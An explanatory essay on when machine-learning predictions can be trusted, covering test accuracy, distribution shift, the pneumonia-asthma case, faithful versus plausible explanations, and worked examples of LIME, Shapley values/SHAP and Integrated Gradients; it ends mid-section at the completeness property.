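# Can a machine-learning model be trusted? Explanations and guarantees for individual predictions

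## What does it mean to trust a model or one of its predictions?

In machine learning, a general-purpose procedure fits a computer program to examples, so nobody has to write out the rules of the task by hand. The resulting program is called a model. Banks use models to assess loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and email services use them to catch spam. A good model is right most of the time, and its developers can usually estimate how often. But a doctor needs to know whether the model is right about a particular patient, and can't determine that from its overall accuracy.

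### Classifiers, scores and test accuracy

Many of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or the text of an email, and assigns it to one of several classes, such as "ill" and "healthy". It calculates the class from properties of the input called features, such as the brightness of each pixel, a patient's age, or the presence of a particular word. Most classifiers are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions, which are set by training. The developers collect examples for which the right class, called the label, is already known. The training procedure runs the examples through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatches, and repeats this many times. The finished function need not follow a rule that a person would recognise.

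Usually the function produces a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores often lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a photograph through Inception, an image classifier from Google, and got 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The first score can safely be read as a 32% chance that the picture shows an electric guitar only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions scored 0.8 turn out to be true. Making scores add up to 1 does not calibrate them.

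To find out how good a classifier is, developers hold back some of the labelled examples during training, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the result as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *n* is the number of test cases, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input in case *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its true class. In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so test accuracy is one minus the whole expression. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

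Developers want this number to estimate the expected error, which is the average error over all the new cases that the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to hold. The test cases must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. They must be independent draws from the same population. And there must be enough of them, which is often the easy part. With 10,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 99% is correct to within about a fifth of a percentage point. But even when all three conditions hold, the result is an average and doesn't show which cases the model got wrong.

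Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease and 100 of them are ill. A model that ignores its input and calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the ill people. Because it is always right about healthy people and always wrong about ill ones, 99% is the chance of a correct answer only for someone picked at random about whom we know nothing else. Knowing even one symptom may change that chance. Google's online machine-learning course gives a less extreme example, with 91 benign tumours and 9 malignant ones. Its classifier gets 91 of the 100 right, the same score as calling every tumour benign, and misses 8 of the 9 malignant ones.

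### Distribution shift

In practice, the condition that fails most easily is that the new cases come from the same population as the test cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and those its developers trained or tested it on. Ribeiro and his co-authors demonstrated its effect with a classifier that sorted online newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94.0% accurate on held-back posts from the same collection but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The classifier depended on quirks of the collection, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, was less accurate on the held-back posts (88.6%) but more accurate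 on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that generalized worse.

Shift can occur within a single setting. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation while their models and thresholds stayed the same. All four performed worse than they had in validation. The decline was more closely associated with changes in clinical routine, such as which data staff entered and how late, than with changes in the patients. The evidence for this ranking of causes is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself, because the study covered only four anonymised systems and included no experiment.

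The amount of performance a model loses on outside data varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found a loss in all six studies it covered. In one, specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. In another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, did worse. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when outside researchers checked it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

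### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use, and trusting a prediction, which means relying on a single output enough to act on it. A hospital deciding whether to install such a system has to judge the model, which it does once or occasionally, using evidence about many cases. A doctor deciding whether to believe one of the system's alerts has to judge a prediction, and must do so again for every patient.

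Trust in a model and trust in one of its predictions can each be justified without the other. A hospital may have good reason to install a model that is right 99 times in 100, and a doctor may have good reason to set aside its output for a patient quite unlike those in the training data. For the reverse case, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a two-class model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might do better for some groups of applicants than for others. Few lenders would want such a model as a whole, but a loan officer who knew the pattern could use some of its predictions. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct has nothing to do with its general performance and means having access to the pattern that separates its right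 answers from its wrong ones. This seems right for a single prediction but too strong for a model, because someone choosing a system for a whole hospital has to care how many patients it gets wrong, whether or not the mistakes follow a pattern.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the one who receives it. The two often don't match. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. In effect, the classifier detected snow. The team then showed ten of its predictions, eight correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world.

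Jacovi and colleagues define the distinction in terms of a contract, meaning a stated behaviour such as "classifies correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. A person trusts the model if she believes it can do so and accepts the risk of being wrong. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If their trust does not change, something else caused it, such as a well-designed screen. Under this definition, trust can be unwarranted even when the model is trustworthy.

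For most purposes, warranted trust can be defined more simply as reliance on a model based on evidence that it has the property in question. The causal test helps decide what counts as evidence. An observation counts only if it would probably have been different had the model lacked the property. Correct answers on cases similar to those the model will be used on therefore count as evidence, but the look of the interface does not.

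Some philosophers would object to talking of trust in a model. On a widely held view, trust is reliance plus something more, which Annette Baier identified as the possibility of betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) applies this view to AI and questions whether a tool can have the commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word because people attribute intentions to AI systems, but this is a fact about people and does not answer the objection. The choice of word matters little for assessing predictions, because someone who agrees with Baier can say "warranted reliance" instead and would need the same evidence.

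### What can go wrong around the model

A model can do exactly what its developers asked and still not deserve trust. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, trace an analysis from a real-world goal to data, a mathematical problem, an algorithm for solving it, and the code that runs the algorithm. Trust can fail at each step. The data may come from places or times unlike those where the result will be used. The mathematical problem may be a poor substitute for the goal, as when a skin cancer detector responds to the ink marks surgeons make on the skin.

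Health systems have had the same problem with algorithms that estimate how much care patients need but were trained on past costs of care. Cost reflects access to care as well as illness. *Toward universal representations of the living* points out that, as a result, patients from marginalised groups may be sicker than others with the same risk score. Even an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would have this flaw.

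As an example of problems with code, Broderick and her co-authors describe a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election that one of them helped build for *The Economist*. It went live with bugs and conceptual mistakes, some of which outside readers found, and the team had to publish a corrected version. They also observe that much research focuses on whether algorithms solve their mathematical problems, probably because that question has a fairly objective answer. A proof that an algorithm solves its problem can be valid even if the problem is the wrong one to solve.

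### Reasons and guarantees

How much evidence someone should want before trusting a prediction depends on what a mistake would do. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, names medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as decisions to which AI systems contribute and which affect a person's life. These decisions are high-stakes because errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse, and fall on an identifiable person. Because one person bears the error, a low average error rate offers little reassurance. The user of a spam filter goes through thousands of its decisions and can live with a few mistakes, while a patient may get only one diagnosis. The person who relies on a prediction is also not always the one harmed by a mistake. With a credit score, the loan officer risks a default,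 and the applicant risks losing a loan that she would have repaid.

Two kinds of evidence could warrant trust in a single prediction. One is an explanation of why the model made it. The other is a guarantee that limits how often, or whether, such a prediction can be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction using the example of a doctor, whom people may trust because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. An explanation helps only if the user understands how the model actually reached its answer and has some idea of what good reasoning about the matter looks like, and for a track record to help, the past cases must resemble the future ones.

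Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use a Google DeepMind model with a strong record. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that it placed the landfall of Hurricane Isaias in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana. The meteorologist Michael Lowry argues for the model by saying that no other computer model has performed as well. A strict guarantee, unlike a track record, comes with a proof that errors will stay within a stated limit if certain assumptions hold.

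A convincing reason can accompany a wrong answer. Inception, an image classifier, labelled an acoustic guitar "electric". Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME, their method for finding the parts of an input that most influence a prediction, and it highlighted the fretboard. They remark that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the top answer is wrong, because it shows the classifier behaving reasonably. That is defensible as a comment on the model, but the explanation is little use to someone who has to act on the prediction. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the same explanation could have accompanied a correct answer. Phillips and colleagues accordingly treat the accuracy of an explanation and the accuracy of a decision as separate matters.

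A model's answers can also be reliable when nobody knows the reasons for them. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a model on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye, and it identified the patient's sex correctly in 86.5% of test cases. Clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. Researchers have since tried to explain such predictions with heat maps and quantitative analyses, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, still describes the features behind them as elusive. Counting the correct answers is enough to show that the model is mostly right, even if those features are unknown. But on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was correct for 85.4% of the healthy eyes there, but for only 69.4%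 of those with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the model uses the fovea. If they had known that beforehand, they could have said which patients' predictions to doubt.

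## What does it mean to understand why a prediction was made?

Someone who asks why a model predicted that a patient would survive may want to know how the model produced that prediction, what reasons there are to believe it, or what will keep the patient alive. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless as an answer to another.

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), distinguished asking why something is the case from asking why we should believe it. Someone who asks why the planets move in elliptical orbits already accepts that they do and wants an explanation. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks "Why should this be so?" wants evidence that it will. Hempel thought the two questions were connected, because an adequate explanation of why something is the case should also be able to serve as a reason to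 believe it.

An account of how a model produced the output "low risk" explains the output. It is at most a reason to believe that the model produced that output, not that the risk is low. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish a rejected loan applicant's question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing causes inside a model from causes in the world.

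### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

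The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple calculations. On one dataset, a neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, did so in 77% of pairs. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home.

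Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It computes the probability of death, *p*, from a sum of separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *β*<sub>0</sub> is a constant, *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve that gives a number of points for each value of feature *j*, and *f<sub>ij</sub>* does the same for a pair of features. The model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%. Asthma subtracts points, so the new model had learned the same pattern as the old one.

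Suppose the model puts a patient with asthma at low risk. It does so because the asthma term, along with others, lowered her total. The model's record on the 4,352 patients whom the researchers held back for testing is a good reason to believe that she will survive if doctors treat her as they treated those patients. It is hardly any reason to believe that she would survive at home, because few patients with asthma in the data had received so little care. If her risk is in fact low, it is because intensive care saves patients like her; without that care, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

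The hospital needed to know why the prediction was true, because the treatment made it true and sending the patient home would take that treatment away. An insurer who only wanted to forecast deaths under current practice could manage without knowing this.

Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its curve. They suspected the same fault in the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk. Repairing the model would probably make it slightly less accurate on the test patients, for whom the pattern held, so a choice based on test accuracy alone would favor the unrepaired model.

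### Four kinds of answer about the model

The most complete answer to the question about the model is a trace of the whole computation. For the pneumonia model, this means adding up 56 numbers, which anyone could do with a calculator. A developer can use a trace to find a bug or to predict exactly how an edit will change the output. For a network with millions of adjustable numbers, the trace would be just as complete, but no doctor could use it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2017) argues that showing a chain of causes isn't the same as explaining. People rarely want all the causes of an event, so whoever explains it has to pick the one or two that matter to the listener.

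A shorter answer lists the features on which the output depended most. Caruana's team built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. That is too many terms to read through, but for any one patient the researchers could sort them by the points they added. For a patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. The patient had had 40 in total, including 19 in the past year. A doctor can compare a list like this with what she knows about the patient, and may notice a feature that should not be there or that moves the prediction in the wrong direction, as asthma did. The list doesn't show her what would help the patient because, as the researchers stress, the model is not causal. Turning the patient away would keep the count of hospital stays down but would not improve the patient's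 health.

Another kind of answer gives a contrast. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. He calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was an equally good reason to do that.

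Miller illustrates the same point for classifiers with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies using a small table of their features. In the table, spiders have eight legs and eight eyes, beetles have six legs and two eyes, and flies have six legs and five eyes. If a user asks why the program called a picture a beetle and not a spider, the answer is that the animal has six legs. If she asks why it said beetle and not fly, the answer is that the animal has two eyes, since beetles and flies both have six legs. A contrastive answer can leave out everything the two classes share, and the user's choice of foil shows which part of the model she has not understood. People often leave the foil unstated, so the program has to ask or guess. Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's dissenting view that some why-questions have no foil and come from curiosity about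 how a fact fits into the world. This dispute matters less for classifiers, because the other classes are always available as foils.

Contrastive explanations are easily confused with counterfactual ones, which describe a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes the two when there are several classes but acknowledges that the distinction blurs when there are only two. For example, if a lender can only approve or refuse a loan, telling an applicant that another $200 of income would have got her the loan shows her both what separated her from the approved applicants and what she could change.

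The last kind of answer gives conditions that suffice for the output. In Miller's table, eight legs are enough for "spider", whatever the animal's eyes and wings are like. Anyone who knows this can predict the program's output for new pictures without running it, which a list of important features doesn't allow. Asthma is not sufficient for low risk in the pneumonia model, because a high fever and other terms can outweigh it. A claim of sufficiency covers every input that meets the condition, so establishing it for a large model takes a formal proof, not just a few examples. Even then, the condition guarantees only what the output will be, not that it is correct. Miller's imaginary user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and because the program has no class for octopuses, by its table it would call one a spider.

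### Three senses of transparency

Which of these answers a person can get depends partly on how well she can understand the model. Researchers often call a model transparent if people can understand how it works, but Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used such words for several different properties.

In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person understands why a model made a prediction if they can work through every calculation from the input to the prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, so a person may be able to work through a single prediction even when the tree is far too large to understand as a whole.

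Decomposability means that each part of the model makes sense separately. The readmission model is decomposable because each of its terms is a graph that a doctor can look at, although nobody could keep all 4,456 in mind. The inputs must make sense too. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, because staff had entered 0 when they had not measured the rate or had assumed that it was normal. Even a clear part can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may associate flu vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features record old age, infancy and weak immunity.

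Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, such as logistic regression, we can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a proof can reassure a developer who has to retrain a model regularly, but it does not explain why one patient received a low score.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. He also observes that people are not transparent in any of these senses. We accept their explanations anyway, although the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that later produces the explanation.

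### Faithful and plausible explanations

When people can't follow a model directly, they have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the prediction that a separate procedure produces after training and that may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. For example, developers can train a second model on human-written explanations to produce similar text for each prediction. The text will probably sound convincing, but nothing ties it to what the first model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off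 than with none.

In the asthma case, the plausible explanation would have hidden the fault. Most doctors would accept that a patient is at low risk because she is young and breathing normally. The faithful explanation, that she is at low risk because she has asthma, would alarm them, but it is the one they need. A developer who chose between explanation methods by asking doctors which explanations they preferred might well reject the method that gave the faithful one.

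Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human approval as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. In their thought experiment, a program highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a classifier's output. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though every explanation they saw was false. Of the three questions, the program helps users with the one about belief but gives wrong answers to the one about the model.

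They don't think perfect faithfulness is attainable either. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step fails even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Their argument runs as follows:

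1. To check that a model is reliable, we compare its outputs with what happens in the world.
2. To check that an explanation is faithful, we compare it with the model.
3. A claim about how the world works is about the causes or mechanisms that produce what happens. Neither comparison looks at these.
4. Two models can give the same output for every input while working differently inside, one in the way the phenomenon works and the other not. Both are then perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation.
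5. A scientist who has the second model has exactly the same evidence as a scientist who has the first. If both take their explanations to describe the world, one is wrong and the other is right by luck.
6. So reliability and faithfulness, however high, cannot by themselves justify a claim about how the world works.

In one example, a set of networks detected a viral lung infection in chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, which marked their images differently. Further testing exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

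Oh and Jin then suppose that the misleading feature is the way staff position patients for the X-ray, and that it goes along with the disease in every population anyone can test. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture would make identical predictions in every test. Researchers could tell the models apart with a single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person. By assumption no such patient turns up, so they would have to create the case, for instance by editing an image, and to do this they must already know what the disease looks like. Oh and Jin agree that developers can instead build causal knowledge into the model from the start, but that knowledge then comes from the developers and was not discovered in the model.

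The fourth premise is hard to deny, because programmers routinely write different programs that compute the same thing. The fifth is easier to challenge. Most evidence for a claim leaves open the possibility that the claim is false, and we usually still count it as evidence. If models that predict well in many settings tended to work as the world does, good predictions would be some evidence of a shared mechanism. But checking whether they tend to would require cases in which the mechanism was already known. The objection therefore casts doubt on what the argument says about luck, but the conclusion still holds as long as it keeps the words "by themselves".

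Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), is more optimistic about what such models can contribute. Her first example is a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin when more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated. The model shows that people's preferences about their neighbours could produce segregation without racist institutions, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It does not show that they did so in any real city, which would be a how-actually explanation. Researchers tested this many years later and found some limited evidence for it. Following every move of the coins would not have supplied the missing evidence connecting the model to real cities. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

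Sullivan thinks the same is true of opaque models. Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients, predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, but its designers can't say in detail how. In Sullivan's view, it can already explain how it is possible for one model to predict so many diseases from past records, but not why a particular patient became ill. For that, researchers would need outside evidence that the features the model relies on make a real difference to the disease and are not merely stand-ins for something else.

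Oh and Jin accept that a model can suggest possible explanations, but they argue that a description of a model becomes a hypothesis worth taking seriously only if it fits established theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose workings are known, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen holds that the models discover real dependencies in the data, but that we don't know the mechanism behind those dependencies.

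Jensen's description fits the asthma case well. Nobody doubted that the patients with asthma had died less often. The mechanism was the treatment, and the researchers recognised it because they knew how hospitals handle asthma. The most direct test of this explanation would be to withhold intensive care from some of these patients at random, which would be unethical. A weaker test would compare patients with and without asthma who were equally ill on arrival and received the same care. If the patients with asthma no longer did better, that would support the researchers' account, but if they still did, something other than the treatment would have to explain the difference.

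## How do methods that explain an already trained model work?

Most methods for explaining a trained model leave it unchanged and compare its outputs on altered versions of the input, so they work even when nobody understands how the model works internally. They differ in how they alter the input and how they turn the results into an explanation, so they can explain the same prediction differently.

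For example, suppose a hospital has a small model that uses the results of two blood tests, A and B. It outputs 1, for "refer to a specialist", if at least one test is positive, and 0 otherwise. A patient tests positive on both, so the model outputs 1. How much did each test contribute to that output?

The simplest approach is to change one test at a time. If either A or B were negative, the other would keep the output at 1, so each test gets a contribution of zero. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the same example, written as "1 OR 1", to criticize earlier methods that worked this way, because it would be absurd to conclude that neither value had anything to do with the result. The zeros are correct in the sense that neither test made a difference while the other was positive. To find out what the tests do together,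 we have to change both.

### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues applied to the guitar photograph, alters many parts of an input at once and fits a simple model to the results. Its developers demonstrated it in an O'Reilly article with a picture that an image classifier had labelled "tree frog". LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies, and greys out a random selection of patches in each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for "tree frog". It then fits a weighted sum, with one weight per patch, that reproduces those scores as closely as possible, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.

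The patches with the highest numbers are the explanation. For "tree frog", they mainly showed the frog's face. The classifier's next guess was "pool table", which the developers attribute to the frog's hands and eyes looking a little like billiard balls on a green background.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

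Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original input and *z* is an altered copy. The list *z′* has a one for each part of the original that the copy still has and a zero for each part it lacks. *D* measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ determines how quickly a copy's weight π falls with that distance. The term Ω penalises complicated explanations. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limited how many parts could have a nonzero number. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining a prediction made by a combination of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one made by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

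For the blood tests there are four possible copies: both tests positive, only A positive, only B positive, and neither positive. The model outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0 for them. If all four copies count equally, the best fit gives each test 1/2. If each removed test halves a copy's weight, each test gets 1/3, and if each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, each test gets 1/11. The more LIME concentrates on close copies, the closer these values get to zero, which is the value each test gets when we change one test at a time. The result therefore depends on σ, and nothing about the patient or the model determines what σ should be.

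The fitted sum may also fail to match the prediction it is meant to explain. With equal weights, the sum is 1/4 plus 1/2 for each positive test, so it gives 1¼ for a patient with two positive tests, when the model's output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sum may fit badly when the model is far from linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result. They also point out that patches can't explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

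### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the earnings. A player's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings.

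Start with both blood tests negative, where the output is 0. If A turns positive first, it raises the output to 1 and B adds nothing. If B turns positive first, B gets the whole 1 and A gets nothing. The average over the two orders is 1/2 for each test. With *n* features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

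*N* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every group of features that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when we know only the features in *S*. The term in brackets is the change in output when we add feature *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The difficult part is *v*, because most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common ways to fill in the missing values. We can copy them from one reference case, such as a patient with two negative tests. We can take them from many other cases at random and average the model's outputs. Or we can average only over cases that match the patient on the features we know.

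The result can change with the baseline, which is the reference case or set of cases. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all four combinations of input values as equally likely. The average output is then already 3/4, so only 1/4 remains to divide, and each value gets 1/8. If the baseline is instead a patient with A positive and B negative, its output is already 1, so both tests get zero. Because an attribution is always a comparison, someone who reads that a test contributed 1/2 has to know whom the patient is being compared with.

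Random filling and matching give different results when features are correlated. Suppose another model uses test A but not test B, half of all patients are positive on A, and the two tests always agree. For a patient who is positive on both, random filling gives A a contribution of 1/2 and B nothing. Matching gives 1/4 to each, because knowing that B is positive is enough to infer that A is too, and so to predict the output. Giving credit to B makes sense if we want to know how informative each test is about the output, but not if we want to know what the model uses. However, random filling also runs the model on patients with one positive and one negative test, who never occur, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

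In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which made Shapley values a standard tool in machine learning. They define SHAP values by matching, but matching is hard to compute, so they usually approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to random filling. Exact calculation is also hard because the number of groups doubles with every feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

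For other models, a program can sample some of the orders or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum to altered copies as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that, if the copies are weighted in a certain way, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. The copy with every feature present and the copy with none get infinite weight, so the sum must match the model's output exactly for both. For the blood tests and the all-negative baseline, the two contributions must therefore add up to 1, and since the tests play the same role, each gets 1/2.

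### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, the gradient gives a number for every feature with less computation. Each number is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases very slightly, and a single calculation, much like the one used in training, gives all of them. For an image, the result is a map showing which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

The gradient can miss an input that matters because a network's output often levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When *x* is 2, the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only possible reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

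Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the distance that feature *i* moves. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so *x* gets the full contribution of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients.

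To apply this to the blood tests, we need a model that also gives outputs for values between 0 and 1. The formula A + B − AB agrees with the hospital's model whenever each test is 0 or 1. For the patient with two positive tests, both gradients are zero because, as before, changing one test has no effect while the other is positive. Along the line from two negative tests to two positive ones, each gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives each test 1/2.

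Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as an all-black image for an object classifier. Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black pixel in the photograph always gets an attribution of zero with a black baseline, even if it belongs to a stripe that the classifier uses to recognise a zebra.

### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues based their method on mathematical properties that they thought a good attribution method should have, because they could not find a satisfactory way to test attributions. One proposed test alters the pixels that a method rates highest and checks how far the model's score falls. But a surprising result could be due to the attribution method, the model, or the altered picture being unlike anything the model has seen.

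Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share two such properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline μ:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

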